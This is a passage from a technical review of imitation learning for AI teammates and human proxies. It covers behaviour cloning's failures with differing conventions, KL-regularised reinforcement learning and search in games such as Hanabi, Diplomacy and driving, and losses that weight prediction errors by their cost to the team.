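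In a study with 36 people in the ring kitchen, teams with CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 51.0 for the clone and 53.0 for an agent trained with a maximum-entropy population. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. This preference is clearer than the gain in points, because the reported margins for the two highest scores overlap. Each person played eight rounds in a row with each agent, which may be too few to show what CooT can do, since it kept improving for about 15 games with artificial partners. CooT has no earlier games to draw on when it first plays with someone.

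*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) gives the policy a different input, a description of what the player is trying to do. A vision-language model describes each player's distinctive behaviour in recorded games. A second network learns to produce an encoded version of such descriptions from recent play, and the policy uses it to choose actions. In the corridor, a description like "keep left" could make a clone stay on one side for a whole game.

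Paired with a human proxy rather than a real person, this agent earned 152 points in a small kitchen, compared with 116 for a clone with the same policy network. In a kitchen where the cooks work separately, the agent earned 228 and the clone 216. In a robot task, using random vectors in place of the descriptions still did better than the plain clone, so the meaning of the words may account for only part of the improvement.

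### Allowing for mistakes

Better inputs do not stop a clone from copying people's slips. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, change the loss so that the clone can choose an action close to the recorded one. For each recorded action a, let C(s, a) contain every action within a distance Δ of it. The loss is

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{(s,a)}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}\hat\pi(a'\mid s)\log\pi(a'\mid s),$$

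where π̂ is the policy restricted to C(s, a) and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses a single action anywhere in C(s, a). Across the whole dataset, this favours a simple rule that stays near what people did. If Δ is zero, the loss is ordinary log loss. If Δ is large enough to include every action, any policy that always does the same thing in a given state has the minimum loss, however bad it is.

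Twenty people each spent two minutes teaching a robot arm to play air hockey, and their recordings included misses and off-centre hits. In 50 tests per method, the arm hit the puck significantly more often with the new loss than with plain cloning or either of two other methods for imperfect demonstrations (p < 0.001 for each). In simulations, the new loss outperformed the other methods less reliably when the demonstrator was usually perfect but occasionally far off. Setting Δ much larger than people's actual errors could make the new loss perform worse than plain cloning.

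Sagheb and Losey assume that all the demonstrations are attempts at one consistent policy, which is false when people follow different conventions. Suppose the corridor allows any direction from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and people choose one end or the other. With Δ = 1, walking straight ahead (0) is close enough to both, so a clone that always walks straight at its partner has the minimum loss. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, and it is unclear whether "move left" is closer to "move up" or to "interact".

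### Sampling or taking the most probable action

A trained clone can draw its actions at random from its predicted probabilities or always take the most probable one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested both for every method, and taking the most probable action scored higher in all 40 comparisons. A clone trained on 32 demonstrations of a hopping task averaged 2,253 points when it took the most probable action and 1,135 when it drew actions at random.

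In a team, the most probable action can be the wrong choice. Overcooked players wait on about half of all steps. If a clone gives "wait" a probability of 0.5, divides the rest among several moves, and always takes its most probable action, it may stand still until something else in the kitchen changes. A clone that samples from the same probabilities would wait for one step on average before moving.

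When people follow different conventions, always taking the clone's most probable action has much the same effect as training with reverse KL on whole games. If 55 per cent of recorded people keep left, the clone always goes left. This requires no extra training. It suits a clone used as a teammate better than one used as a human proxy, because a proxy has to sample to reproduce people's variety and mistakes. A compromise is to square the probabilities and rescale them, which turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.84 and 0.16.

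### When the demonstrators knew more

According to the online essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, when people act on information that the clone cannot see, the clone in effect guesses that information, then acts as confidently as someone who knew it. The essay attributes to this some of the false statements by the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned from text by people who often knew what they were writing about.

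The same thing happens in the corridor. The recorded people know which side their partner will take, so they never slow down to look. The clone lacks this information but has no examples of slowing down, so it picks a side at random and walks on at full speed. It already predicts correctly that people go left half the time, so correcting its probabilities would not help. More recordings of the same kind would only strengthen its prediction that nobody slows down.

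In principle, giving the clone everything the demonstrator knew would prevent such guesses, but it is easy to leave something out, and the clone's behavior does not reveal the omission. Another remedy is to limit the demonstrators to what the clone will see. For example, pairs of strangers who do not know each other's habits would slow down, and log loss would teach the clone to do the same. The essay also describes the reverse case, in which a clone that knows more than the demonstrator wastes time gathering information it does not need.

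### Loss or inputs?

One way to find the source of a failure is to check whether any policy with the clone's inputs could do well. In the corridor, every memoryless policy collides with people half the time on average, so the failure comes from the inputs.

The doorway example is different, because either better inputs or a loss that accounted for the harm of a jam would help. Clone A could not tell the doorway from an ordinary corridor, but a policy with the same inputs that always gave way would never cause a jam, and giving way elsewhere did no harm in that example. Log loss rules this policy out because people walk on nine times in ten. Copied slips are also a problem with the loss, since a policy can leave them out without any new information.

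The clone at the worktop has a third kind of problem, which is that no recording shows a person walking to the right end to get the onions. The clone can see the onions and could walk over to get them, but none of these ways of comparing a policy with the recordings can supply the missing example.

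## What is gained by adding reward or search to imitation?

The game's reward can provide information that the recordings lack. When the clone is at the worktop, the team earns 200 points if it walks over to the onions and nothing if it stays. An agent can discover this by trial and error in a simulator, but training on reward alone may also lead it to conventions that no person uses. Researchers have therefore combined reward with imitation by training the agent to seek reward while penalizing it for departing from a clone's behavior.

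### A penalty for departing from the clone

Let q be the cloned policy in some state, and let Q(a) be the reward that the team can expect from then on if the agent takes action a. The agent's policy π should maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for departing from the clone. At λ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and as λ grows, its policy approaches the clone's.

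To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\lambda(a)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b q(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

Solving the first equation for Q(a) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_λ. The best policy is therefore π_λ, which gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the cloned policy times exp(Q/λ). The table shows the effect on three actions worth 0, 1 and 3 points.

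| | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 3 | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| λ = 10 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| λ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.92 |

The formula changes the clone's probabilities substantially only when the actions differ greatly in value. At the doorway, clone A gives way with a probability of only 0.1. Early in a game, giving way yields about 300 more productive steps than pushing ahead, if people play the rest of the game. With λ = 50, the formula raises the probability of giving way to 0.98. Elsewhere in that kitchen, the two actions are equally good, so the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do.

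The penalty can also steer self-play towards a human convention. In the task where two agents earn a point for choosing the same square out of two, suppose people choose the left square nine times in ten. In plain self-play, a pair that starts on the right stays there. If each agent instead repeatedly applies the formula to its partner's latest policy, with λ = 0.5, the pair switches to the left square and eventually chooses it 98 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak and the pair stays on the right.

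In a longer game, the formula applies at every step if Q also subtracts later penalties. Reinforcement learning includes the penalty in training. *Search* instead estimates Q during play by simulating what might follow each action.

### A few recorded moves can settle the convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents by self-play with a loss that includes the log loss on a few recorded moves by the group that the agent will join. They did not train a separate behavioral clone.

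In a traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid to reach goals and lose points when they collide. Across 20 runs of plain self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. Twenty recorded moves, two per driver, were enough to guide self-play to a group's convention. Cloning those moves alone did not produce a competent driver.

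In a second game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. There are 6,840 ways to give the landmarks different symbols. Cloning alone worked for the speaker, who only has to choose the right symbol, but failed for the listener, who also has to move. Self-play with relatively few recorded moves worked for both.

The third game offers each agent 1 point for stepping on a plant, or 5 points each if both step on a stag together. Plain self-play never led to joint hunting, because early in training a hunter's partner seldom turns up. Agents given a moderate number of moves recorded from hunting pairs often learned to hunt, and then earned more than agents that had trained together without recordings. So the recordings helped the agents find a better convention as well as a compatible one. But the partners in all three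 games were artificial agents with stable conventions, and they are easier to coordinate with than a group of people with different habits.

### Search that predicts people better than the clone

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search can increase an agent's reward and make it more human-like at the same time. In chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard way of exploring promising lines of play. When a clone guides it, this search behaves much like reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

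For chess players rated around 1900, the clone's first choice matched the human move 53.2 per cent of the time, and adding search raised this to 54.3 per cent. For players rated around 1100, the gain was only 0.2 points. In professional Go games, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. These gains are small but well outside the margin of error. With some of the settings that improved prediction, the clone with search also beat the clone alone in more than 90 per cent of games. With some further processing, search also lowered the log loss on human moves. Strong players plan ahead, and a clone without search has trouble reproducing the moves that result. A proxy for skilled human players may therefore need search too.

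Jacob and colleagues developed versions of the method, called piKL, for games with simultaneous moves or hidden cards. For Hanabi, they trained a clone on about 236,000 human games. Their search samples hands the agent might hold, plays each possible move forward with the clone, and averages the final scores to estimate Q. The table gives results when both players search.

| | Human moves predicted | Score when sampling actions | Score when taking the most probable action |
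|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| λ = 10 | About the same | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| λ = 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |

The clone made many mistakes, partly because it sometimes sampled an unlikely action and partly because the recordings contain bad moves. Search avoided many of these mistakes while still following the human signalling conventions. It was especially good at preventing the third wrong play, which greatly changes Q.

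Removing the penalty worsened both the predictions and the score. Each player searches on the assumption that the other plays like the clone. This assumption is nearly true when a penalty keeps both players close to the clone, but false when neither has a penalty. All these scores come from agents playing with each other, so they do not show how well people would do with these agents.

### Diplomacy: modelling people without copying them

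The clone can serve both as an anchor for the agent's moves and as a model of the other players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a different value of λ for each role. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe but need each other's support to advance. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

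The agent, Diplodocus, plans as though each player's λ were drawn at random from a range. Players with a high λ stay close to the clone, and players with a low λ mostly pursue points. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ, so it can respond well to human habits without copying them. Planning for a range of λ also lets it account for people who blunder less than the clone.

Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the points in a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. An equal share would be 14 per cent. The two versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. A best response to the clone averaged 23 per cent and ranked sixth, and an agent trained by self-play without human data averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd.

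The tournament scores have standard errors of 4 points, too large to separate Diplodocus from the best response to the clone. A larger test among artificial agents does separate them, with Diplodocus scoring 28 to 29 per cent and the best response 18 per cent. In that test, an agent that started from human play and then trained by self-play without a penalty scored only 15 per cent, so starting from a clone was not enough to keep it compatible with others. Three expert players reviewed the tournament without knowing which agent was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. But Diplomacy has only one winner, so a high score also reflects skill at competing.

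### Hanabi with human partners

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built an agent for a fully cooperative game and tested it with people. They used the penalty in three places:

1. They generated 250,000 Hanabi games by search, with λ around 1, 2, 5 or 10, and cloned the results. This produced a human model with adjustable skill.
2. They trained a best response to that model, with a small penalty for departing from a clone of real people.
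3. During play, the agent searches with a strong penalty for departing from this best response, so that search corrects only serious errors in unfamiliar positions.

The penalty in the second step helps prevent the agent from exploiting the human model. In the earlier example with 100 unusual plans, suppose the clone would follow any given plan only once in a million games. The penalty for following it is λ log 1,000,000, or about 14λ. With λ = 5, the plan has to look 69 points better than normal play before the agent prefers it. Small errors in the clone are unlikely to create a difference that large.

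Fifty-six people, from newcomers to experts, each played one game with this agent, one with an ordinary best response to a clone, and one with a human expert. The average scores were 17.2, 16.7 and 14.5, respectively, with standard errors between 1.3 and 1.5. The two agents' scores are therefore statistically indistinguishable, and even their lead over the human experts is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues then had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097). They achieved perfect scores in 32 per cent of games with the new agent and 23 per cent with the ordinary best response (p = 0.058). This suggests a modest improvement, but the researchers did not test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which steps contributed to any improvement. Generating the games for the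 first step took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

### Driving with half an hour of human data

For driving agents, the anchor may need little human data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned 30 minutes of recorded driving and added a small penalty to self-play. The only reward was for reaching a destination. The table shows each agent's results in 10,000 new scenes where the other cars replayed recorded human driving.

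| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44% | 14% |
| Self-play | 67% | 27% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76% | 15% |

The two self-play agents did about equally well when driving among copies of themselves, so the penalty helped mainly in human traffic. The penalised agent collided about as often as the clone but reached its destination far more often. It also avoided many of the clone's bad actions. Replaying the recorded drivers' estimated steering and acceleration took cars off the road in more than 12 per cent of cases, while the penalised agent left the road in 2 to 4 per cent on the training scenes. It still copied some of the bad steering, and copied more of it as λ increased.

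Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. They also added direct penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Plain self-play caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic. Keeping the policy close to a model cloned from 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7 per cent. An imitation model trained on the full dataset, about 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent, but its driving was more human-like on a standard measure of realism.

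The anchored agent's collisions were also milder, with only 2 per cent exceeding 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 per cent for plain self-play. Adding more human data made little difference to the collision rate. An agent anchored to only ten minutes of human data caused fewer collisions than plain self-play but was involved in more overall. In the 200 hardest scenes, even the well-anchored agents caused collisions in 2 to 3 per cent of cases.

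Both studies used replayed cars, which cannot react. The studies therefore test whether an agent can fit in with what people did, but not whether people could anticipate the agent or adjust to it.

### Learning the reward from people

All these methods need a reward, but many tasks have no score. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team faced this problem in the Playhouse, where people can ask an agent for almost anything. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team learned a reward from human judgements. People watched recorded sessions and made about 5.1 million marks at moments when the solver moved towards or away from what the setter had asked for.

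The team trained a network to give each moment t in a session a value U(t), so that the modelled probability of a later moment t′ being better than t is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(t')-U(t))}}.$$

A mark of progress between the two moments trains the network to raise this probability, and a mark of regression trains the network to lower it. The reward at each step is the change in U. The agent started as a clone, then trained on this reward while continuing to minimise log loss on recordings of people.

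In live sessions, people judged that the new agent succeeded 89 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the human rate. The agent has 71 million parameters, and it beat a clone with 165 million in the test that starts from recorded situations. Adding the learned reward therefore helped more than doubling the clone's size did.

The choice of reward also mattered. The team trained another agent with imitation plus rewards from six scripted tasks, such as putting one object next to another. It did well on those tasks but poorly on people's varied requests. It had the same imitation loss to keep it near human behaviour, but a reward can make behaviour worse faster than imitation corrects it.

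An agent trained on a learned reward may avoid a necessary step that looks like a setback, because raters find it easiest to judge immediate progress. The setter's side was also a replay during training, so it could not answer the agent's questions. The method therefore could not teach much about back-and-forth conversation, and the gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions.

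### Limits of the penalty

A good value of λ for one game is a poor guide to the value for another. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. This is one reason λ = 10 suits Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, while values of 0.1 or less suit Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1. Dizdarević and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to build the human-like partners for their Hanabi benchmark, and found that policies trained with λ at 0 or 0.01 drifted far from the clone.

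A teammate and a human proxy may also need different values of λ. The Hanabi search scored best at λ = 0.5 but predicted people best at λ = 10 or more. Choosing a teammate's λ by its prediction accuracy, which is easy to measure on recordings, would therefore lower its score.

Actions to which the clone gives a very low probability are hard to recover. Suppose fetching the onions from the right end takes five actions in a row, each with a cloned probability of 0.01. The total penalty is about 23λ. With λ = 5 that is 115 points, less than the 200-point reward, so the agent fetches the onions. With λ = 10 it is 230 points, and the agent stays where it is. If the clone gives any of the five actions a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite.

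Search that looks only one step ahead may miss the onions at any λ, because after it simulates one step to the right, the clone takes over and may walk straight back. In Diplomacy, search considers at most 30 likely actions per player, all proposed by its policy network, so it cannot choose a good move outside that set.

The direction of the KL divergence can make a large difference. The driving studies use the forward direction, KL(q‖π). In the three-action example with λ = 1, the forward direction gives the best action a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.12 for the reverse. At λ = 10 the two directions give almost the same policy. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical in their games, but it could be when the clone has missed something valuable. However, the forward penalty also does less to stop an agent from exploiting a mistaken Q.

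Q can be wrong because the simulations usually use the clone as the partner. If the clone of a person never walks to the right end, an agent that plans with it will predict that nobody would collect onions left there. No value of λ corrects this, because the error is in both the estimated reward and the anchor.

Finally, staying close to a partner's behaviour is different from learning to work with that partner. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in language models that solve competition mathematics. The partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training. In one method, the model trained alone with a KL penalty for departing from that copy. In the other, called tandem training, the model and the copy wrote each solution together, switching writers at random between words, and the model earned a reward if the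 joint answer was correct. In the test, the trained model and the copy took turns writing one reasoning step each. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts succeeded.

| Training | Alone | With the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| Weak KL penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% |
| Strong KL penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% |

The weak penalty changed almost nothing, and the strong one made the model worse both alone and with its partner. Tandem training kept nearly all of the model's ability when the partner did half the work. The standard errors are about 2 points. Jiao and colleagues tried only two penalty strengths, so a better-chosen one might narrow the gap. The penalty compared the model with a perfect model of the partner, whereas a clone of a person is always imperfect. But the penalty depended only on how far the model's words departed from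 the partner's, while the tandem reward also depended on what the partner did next.

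## Can a loss weigh each error by what it costs the team?

Training an agent with a penalty for departing from a clone uses the reward only after log loss has trained the clone, so the penalty still favors copying the clone's mistakes. Researchers can instead put the reward into the imitation loss, weighting each error in proportion to the reward it loses. The performance difference lemma already weights errors this way.

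If Q*(s, a) is again the expected reward when the demonstrator plays on after action a, a cost-weighted loss for N recorded decisions is

$$L_Q(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[Q^*(s_i,a_i)-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,Q^*(s_i,a)\Big].$$

The weighted error is the average reward lost when the policy replaces the person for a single step. In the doorway game, it is zero on the 99 per cent of steps where both actions are equally good. At the doorway, clone A's probability of pushing ahead is 0.8 higher than people's, and clone B's is 0.1 higher. Their weighted errors per step are 0.01 × 0.8 and 0.01 × 0.1, each multiplied by the number of productive steps lost to a jam, which averages 186 if people would otherwise have kept playing.

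| | Excess log loss per step | Extra chance of a jam per step | Cost-weighted loss, summed over a human game | Steps the team really loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone A | 0.018 | 0.008 | 492 | 222 |
| Clone B | 0.037 | 0.001 | 61 | 54 |

The weighted loss ranks the clones correctly, reversing the order given by log loss, but it overestimates the damage A does. When A also plays the later steps, one jam loses the team only 84 steps on average, because A would soon have jammed the doorway anyway. How much an error hurts the team always depends on how both partners play afterwards. Assuming that the demonstrator plays the later steps is a reasonable approximation for a clone that already plays much like people, such as B, but a poor one for a clone like A.

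### Where the costs come from

Recordings don't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) introduced *AggreVaTe*, an extension of DAgger that collects this information directly. At a random moment in a game, it tries some action, lets the demonstrator finish, and records the resulting cost. In later rounds, the clone plays up to that moment, so the examples come from states that the clone reaches. This takes many games with people, because each game yields only one example and only about one game in 100 would test an action at the doorway. A simulator can finish games with far less effort by using clones in place of people, but then the clones' errors affect the recorded costs.

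A simpler option is to keep log loss and multiply each decision's loss by a weight. If the weight depends only on the state, such as the difference in value between the best and worst actions there, people's own policy still has the lowest expected loss. The weights then matter mainly when the learner can't match that policy in every state. Counting each doorway decision three times is enough to put clone B ahead of clone A.

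Weights that depend on the action change the behaviour the agent learns. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) trains an agent on advice from an AI teacher and gives more weight to advice with a higher estimated *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual play. If giving way at the doorway has weight 1 and pushing ahead has weight 0.1, a clone of people who give way 90 per cent of the time would do so 99 per cent of the time. That suits a teammate, but a human proxy should give way as often as people do.

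### Accurate models that lead to bad decisions

Much of this work began with agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term *objective mismatch* for the problem that the model is trained to predict the next state well, while the planner uses it to earn reward. They took a model with which the planner earned 176 points at balancing a pole on a cart, and deliberately altered the model's last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the log-likelihood on held-out data improved slightly.

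A deliberate attack doesn't show how common a problem is. Lambert and colleagues also compared 1,000 normally trained models. Those that assigned higher likelihood to expert data tended to earn more reward, but this trend did not hold for data from the whole range of states, many of which the task never requires.

Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2017, called *value-aware model learning*. If P is the true distribution of next states, P̂ the model's and V(s′) the reward to expect from state s′ onwards, the loss for one state and action is

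$$\Big(\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')\Big)^2.$$

A partner with a fixed policy is part of the agent's environment, so the same loss could train a human model. If a cook will take one of two equally quick routes to the pot, predicting the wrong one does not hurt the team's performance.

The value function V is unknown while the model is still learning, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. The original method therefore guarded against the worst V in a class of functions. A later version uses the current estimate of V and alternates between improving the model and improving the estimate. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers such losses most useful when the model cannot fully represent its surroundings, which is usually the case with people. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with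 Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that these losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model or value function, and proposes corrections.

### Training a human model through the decision it supports

When a clone serves as a practice partner, its errors matter only through the plan that another agent builds on it. Let μ be the person's policy, μ̂ the model, and π̂ the best response to the model. A *decision-focused loss* is the reward that planning with the model gives up:

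$$\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\mu)-J(\hat\pi,\mu).$$

In the earlier choice between a certain 4 points and a gamble worth 8 or 1 depending on the partner's reply, estimating a 0.9 chance of a good reply as 0.6 has a decision-focused loss of zero. Estimating a 0.4 chance as 0.5 has a loss of 0.2 points. Log loss ranked these two errors the other way round.

The most direct comparison with cross-entropy comes from a game between opponents rather than teammates. In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019), a defender such as a park ranger spreads limited patrols over many targets, and an attacker such as a poacher then picks one. The usual method trains a network with cross-entropy to predict attacks, then plans patrols against those predictions. *Game-focused learning* instead trains the network to maximise an estimate of how well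 the resulting patrols will perform.

Perrault and colleagues tested both methods on human participants' choices in 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24. Game-focused learning gave the defender better results in most settings, although its cross-entropy on new games was 2 to 20 per cent higher. The advantage was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. In simulations, the game-focused network made smaller errors on the targets that contributed most to the defender's result and larger errors on the rest. The size of the other network's errors did not depend on a target's importance.

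With simulated attackers, the cross-entropy model caught up as the data increased, but with the human data it did not. Perrault and colleagues point out that the model left out some factors that may have influenced people, such as a target's position on the screen. This agrees with the theory that log loss gives good results when the learner can represent the demonstrator and has enough data.

To train this way, Perrault and colleagues had to know how attackers would respond to untried patrols. They assumed that people attack target i with probability proportional to exp(wpᵢ + φᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that a patrol covers the target, φᵢ is its attractiveness and w is a known negative number. The learner can infer φᵢ from past attacks and then use the formula to predict the response to any patrol. No comparably simple formula describes how a cook behaves. If every recording has onions at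 the left end of the worktop, the learner cannot work out from the value of a delivery what a person would do if the onions were at the right end.

### Finding the harmful errors afterwards

Finding the errors that did harm in past games doesn't require such a formula. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, do this for robots that predict how people will move. After each drive or walk, they use what the people actually did to work out the best action the robot could have chosen. The *regret* is the reward of that action minus the reward of the robot's own. Regret is high when a car hits a broken-down truck because it expected the truck to pull away, but it can be zero when a car wrongly expects parked cars to turn and still drives well.

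They simulated 96 drives of 20 seconds each and picked out the 20 with the largest error in predicted positions and the 20 with the highest regret. The two groups overlapped by only 35 per cent. They then retrained the predictor on different sets of drives. The table gives the collision cost on held-out high-regret drives.

| Drives used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
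| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 | 1.2 |

These figures are rough because the held-out set contained only three high-regret drives, and training on high-regret drives reduced average regret no more than training on random ones. Using all the data worked even better, so regret is most useful where retraining or labelling is expensive. In a kitchen, it could pick out the recordings worth showing to a person. But the calculation holds the other people's moves fixed, whereas a cook would often have acted differently if their partner had.

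Some methods weight predictions of road users without needing an accident to happen first. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) learn a planning cost from human driving and measure how sensitive it is to each prediction. In their example, two predictions are equally far from the truth, but the one that veers into the car's path gets an error score 25 per cent higher than the other.

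McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, use a similar idea for training. They replace one pedestrian's recorded path with a predicted one, measure how much the car's controls change, and multiply the log loss for that pedestrian by the largest change over several predictions. This improved driving in a simulated suburb. The method requires the controller that the car will use, but no reward function. They regard this as an advantage because good driving is hard to define. Nakamura and colleagues' method can also work without a reward, by comparing the probabilities the planner would have assigned to each action if it had been given people's future behavior.

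*Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports that an evaluation adapted to the criticality of the traffic situation correlates more strongly with driving performance than conventional error measures do. However, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that better cost functions do not solve the larger problem, which is that a new prediction changes how the car drives, and recorded traffic cannot show what would happen next.

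### A robot that works beside a person

The closest test with a cooperative partner is *ManiCast* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2023), in which a robot arm shares a kitchen worktop with a person. *ManiCast* forecasts the person's arm movements so that the robot can stir a pot while the person adds vegetables, or take an object from the person's hand. A model with ordinary training predicts long stretches of stirring well but does badly at the brief moments when a hand enters the robot's space.

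Ideally, every robot plan would have the same cost under the forecast as under the person's true movement. Kedia and colleagues could not train on that objective directly, because collision checks have no usable gradient and engineers often adjust the costs later. Instead, they drew half the training examples from the whole dataset and half from high-cost moments. In one version, they also weighted wrist errors five times as heavily as errors in other joints.

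The average forecast error was higher than with ordinary training, but the error at those moments was lower. In ten handovers, the robot identified the handover point 450 milliseconds earlier than it would have by tracking the person's current position, compared with 189 milliseconds earlier with ordinary training. The standard errors are 125 and 48 milliseconds, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The arm took about as long as before to reach the object (3.96 seconds against 3.87). The human partner in these measurements was a recording. The forecaster first learned from the movements of more than 300 people, but the recordings of collaborative tasks came from only two.

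Little work has followed this up for cooperative partners. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses the same recordings and mentions cost-aware forecasting, but still tries to reduce the average error in joint positions. It argues that a lower average error lets a robot wait less and plan more tightly. No study described here has trained an Overcooked or Hanabi partner with a decision-focused loss and then tested it with people.

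### When the decision changes

A model trained for one decision may be useless for another. When the true chance of a good reply in the gamble is 0.9, any estimate above 3/7 gives a decision-focused loss of zero, so training could stop at 0.6. If the certain reward rises from 4 points to 6, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance is above 5/7. An agent that estimates the chance at 0.6 would then take the 6 points and miss a gamble worth 7.3 points. A model trained by log loss would have moved towards 0.9, which gives the right choice in both games.

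*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) reports this failure in route planning. A traveller predicts the cost of each road and takes the lowest-cost route, while an opponent can add delays to a few roads. On a small grid where the predictor was too simple to capture the true costs, decision-focused training beat plain prediction when there was no opponent. When the opponent added delays, decision-focused training led to 26 per cent more excess travel cost than plain prediction.

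Their remedy is to train on many versions of the decision, with delays on different roads. On the same grid, this made the excess cost 6 per cent lower than plain prediction's with random delays and 14 per cent lower with worst-case delays. But on a real road network, plain prediction still beat every decision-focused method when the costs were easier to predict, and lost to all of them when the costs were harder to predict. For a practice partner, the equivalent would be to train the human model on the decisions of many different agents, including early versions of the agent that will use it.

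### Few examples and sudden jumps

Weighting errors by how much they hurt the team also leaves less data to learn from. A hundred games in the doorway kitchen contain about 33,000 decisions, but errors hurt the team only in the 330 made at the doorway. Decision-focused losses have the further problem that a small change in a prediction usually leaves the plan unchanged and occasionally switches it altogether. In the gamble, the loss is flat on either side of a jump at 3/7, so its gradient never points towards a better estimate.

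Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, measured the resulting instability in a task where a ranger predicts where elephants will be and plans patrols against poachers who already know those locations. The table gives averages over five training runs, and higher results are better for the ranger.

| Training | Prediction error | Ranger's result | Standard deviation of the result |
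|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.11 | −0.83 | 0.01 |
| Through the decision | 0.43 | −0.40 | 0.48 |
| Alternating, with checkpoints chosen by result | 0.46 | −0.17 | 0.01 |

Training through the decision alone gave very different results from run to run. Alternating it with training on prediction made training reliable and gave the best result, even though the predictions were about four times less accurate than the plain predictor's. Training only on prediction and choosing checkpoints by result helped much less, scoring −0.79.

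Kedia and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. A forecaster trained only on high-cost moments falsely predicted an incoming hand in one of nine stirring tests, while one trained on the half-and-half mixture did not. Keeping some ordinary log loss in the mixture therefore seems worthwhile even if only the team's result matters.

### A better partner may be a worse likeness

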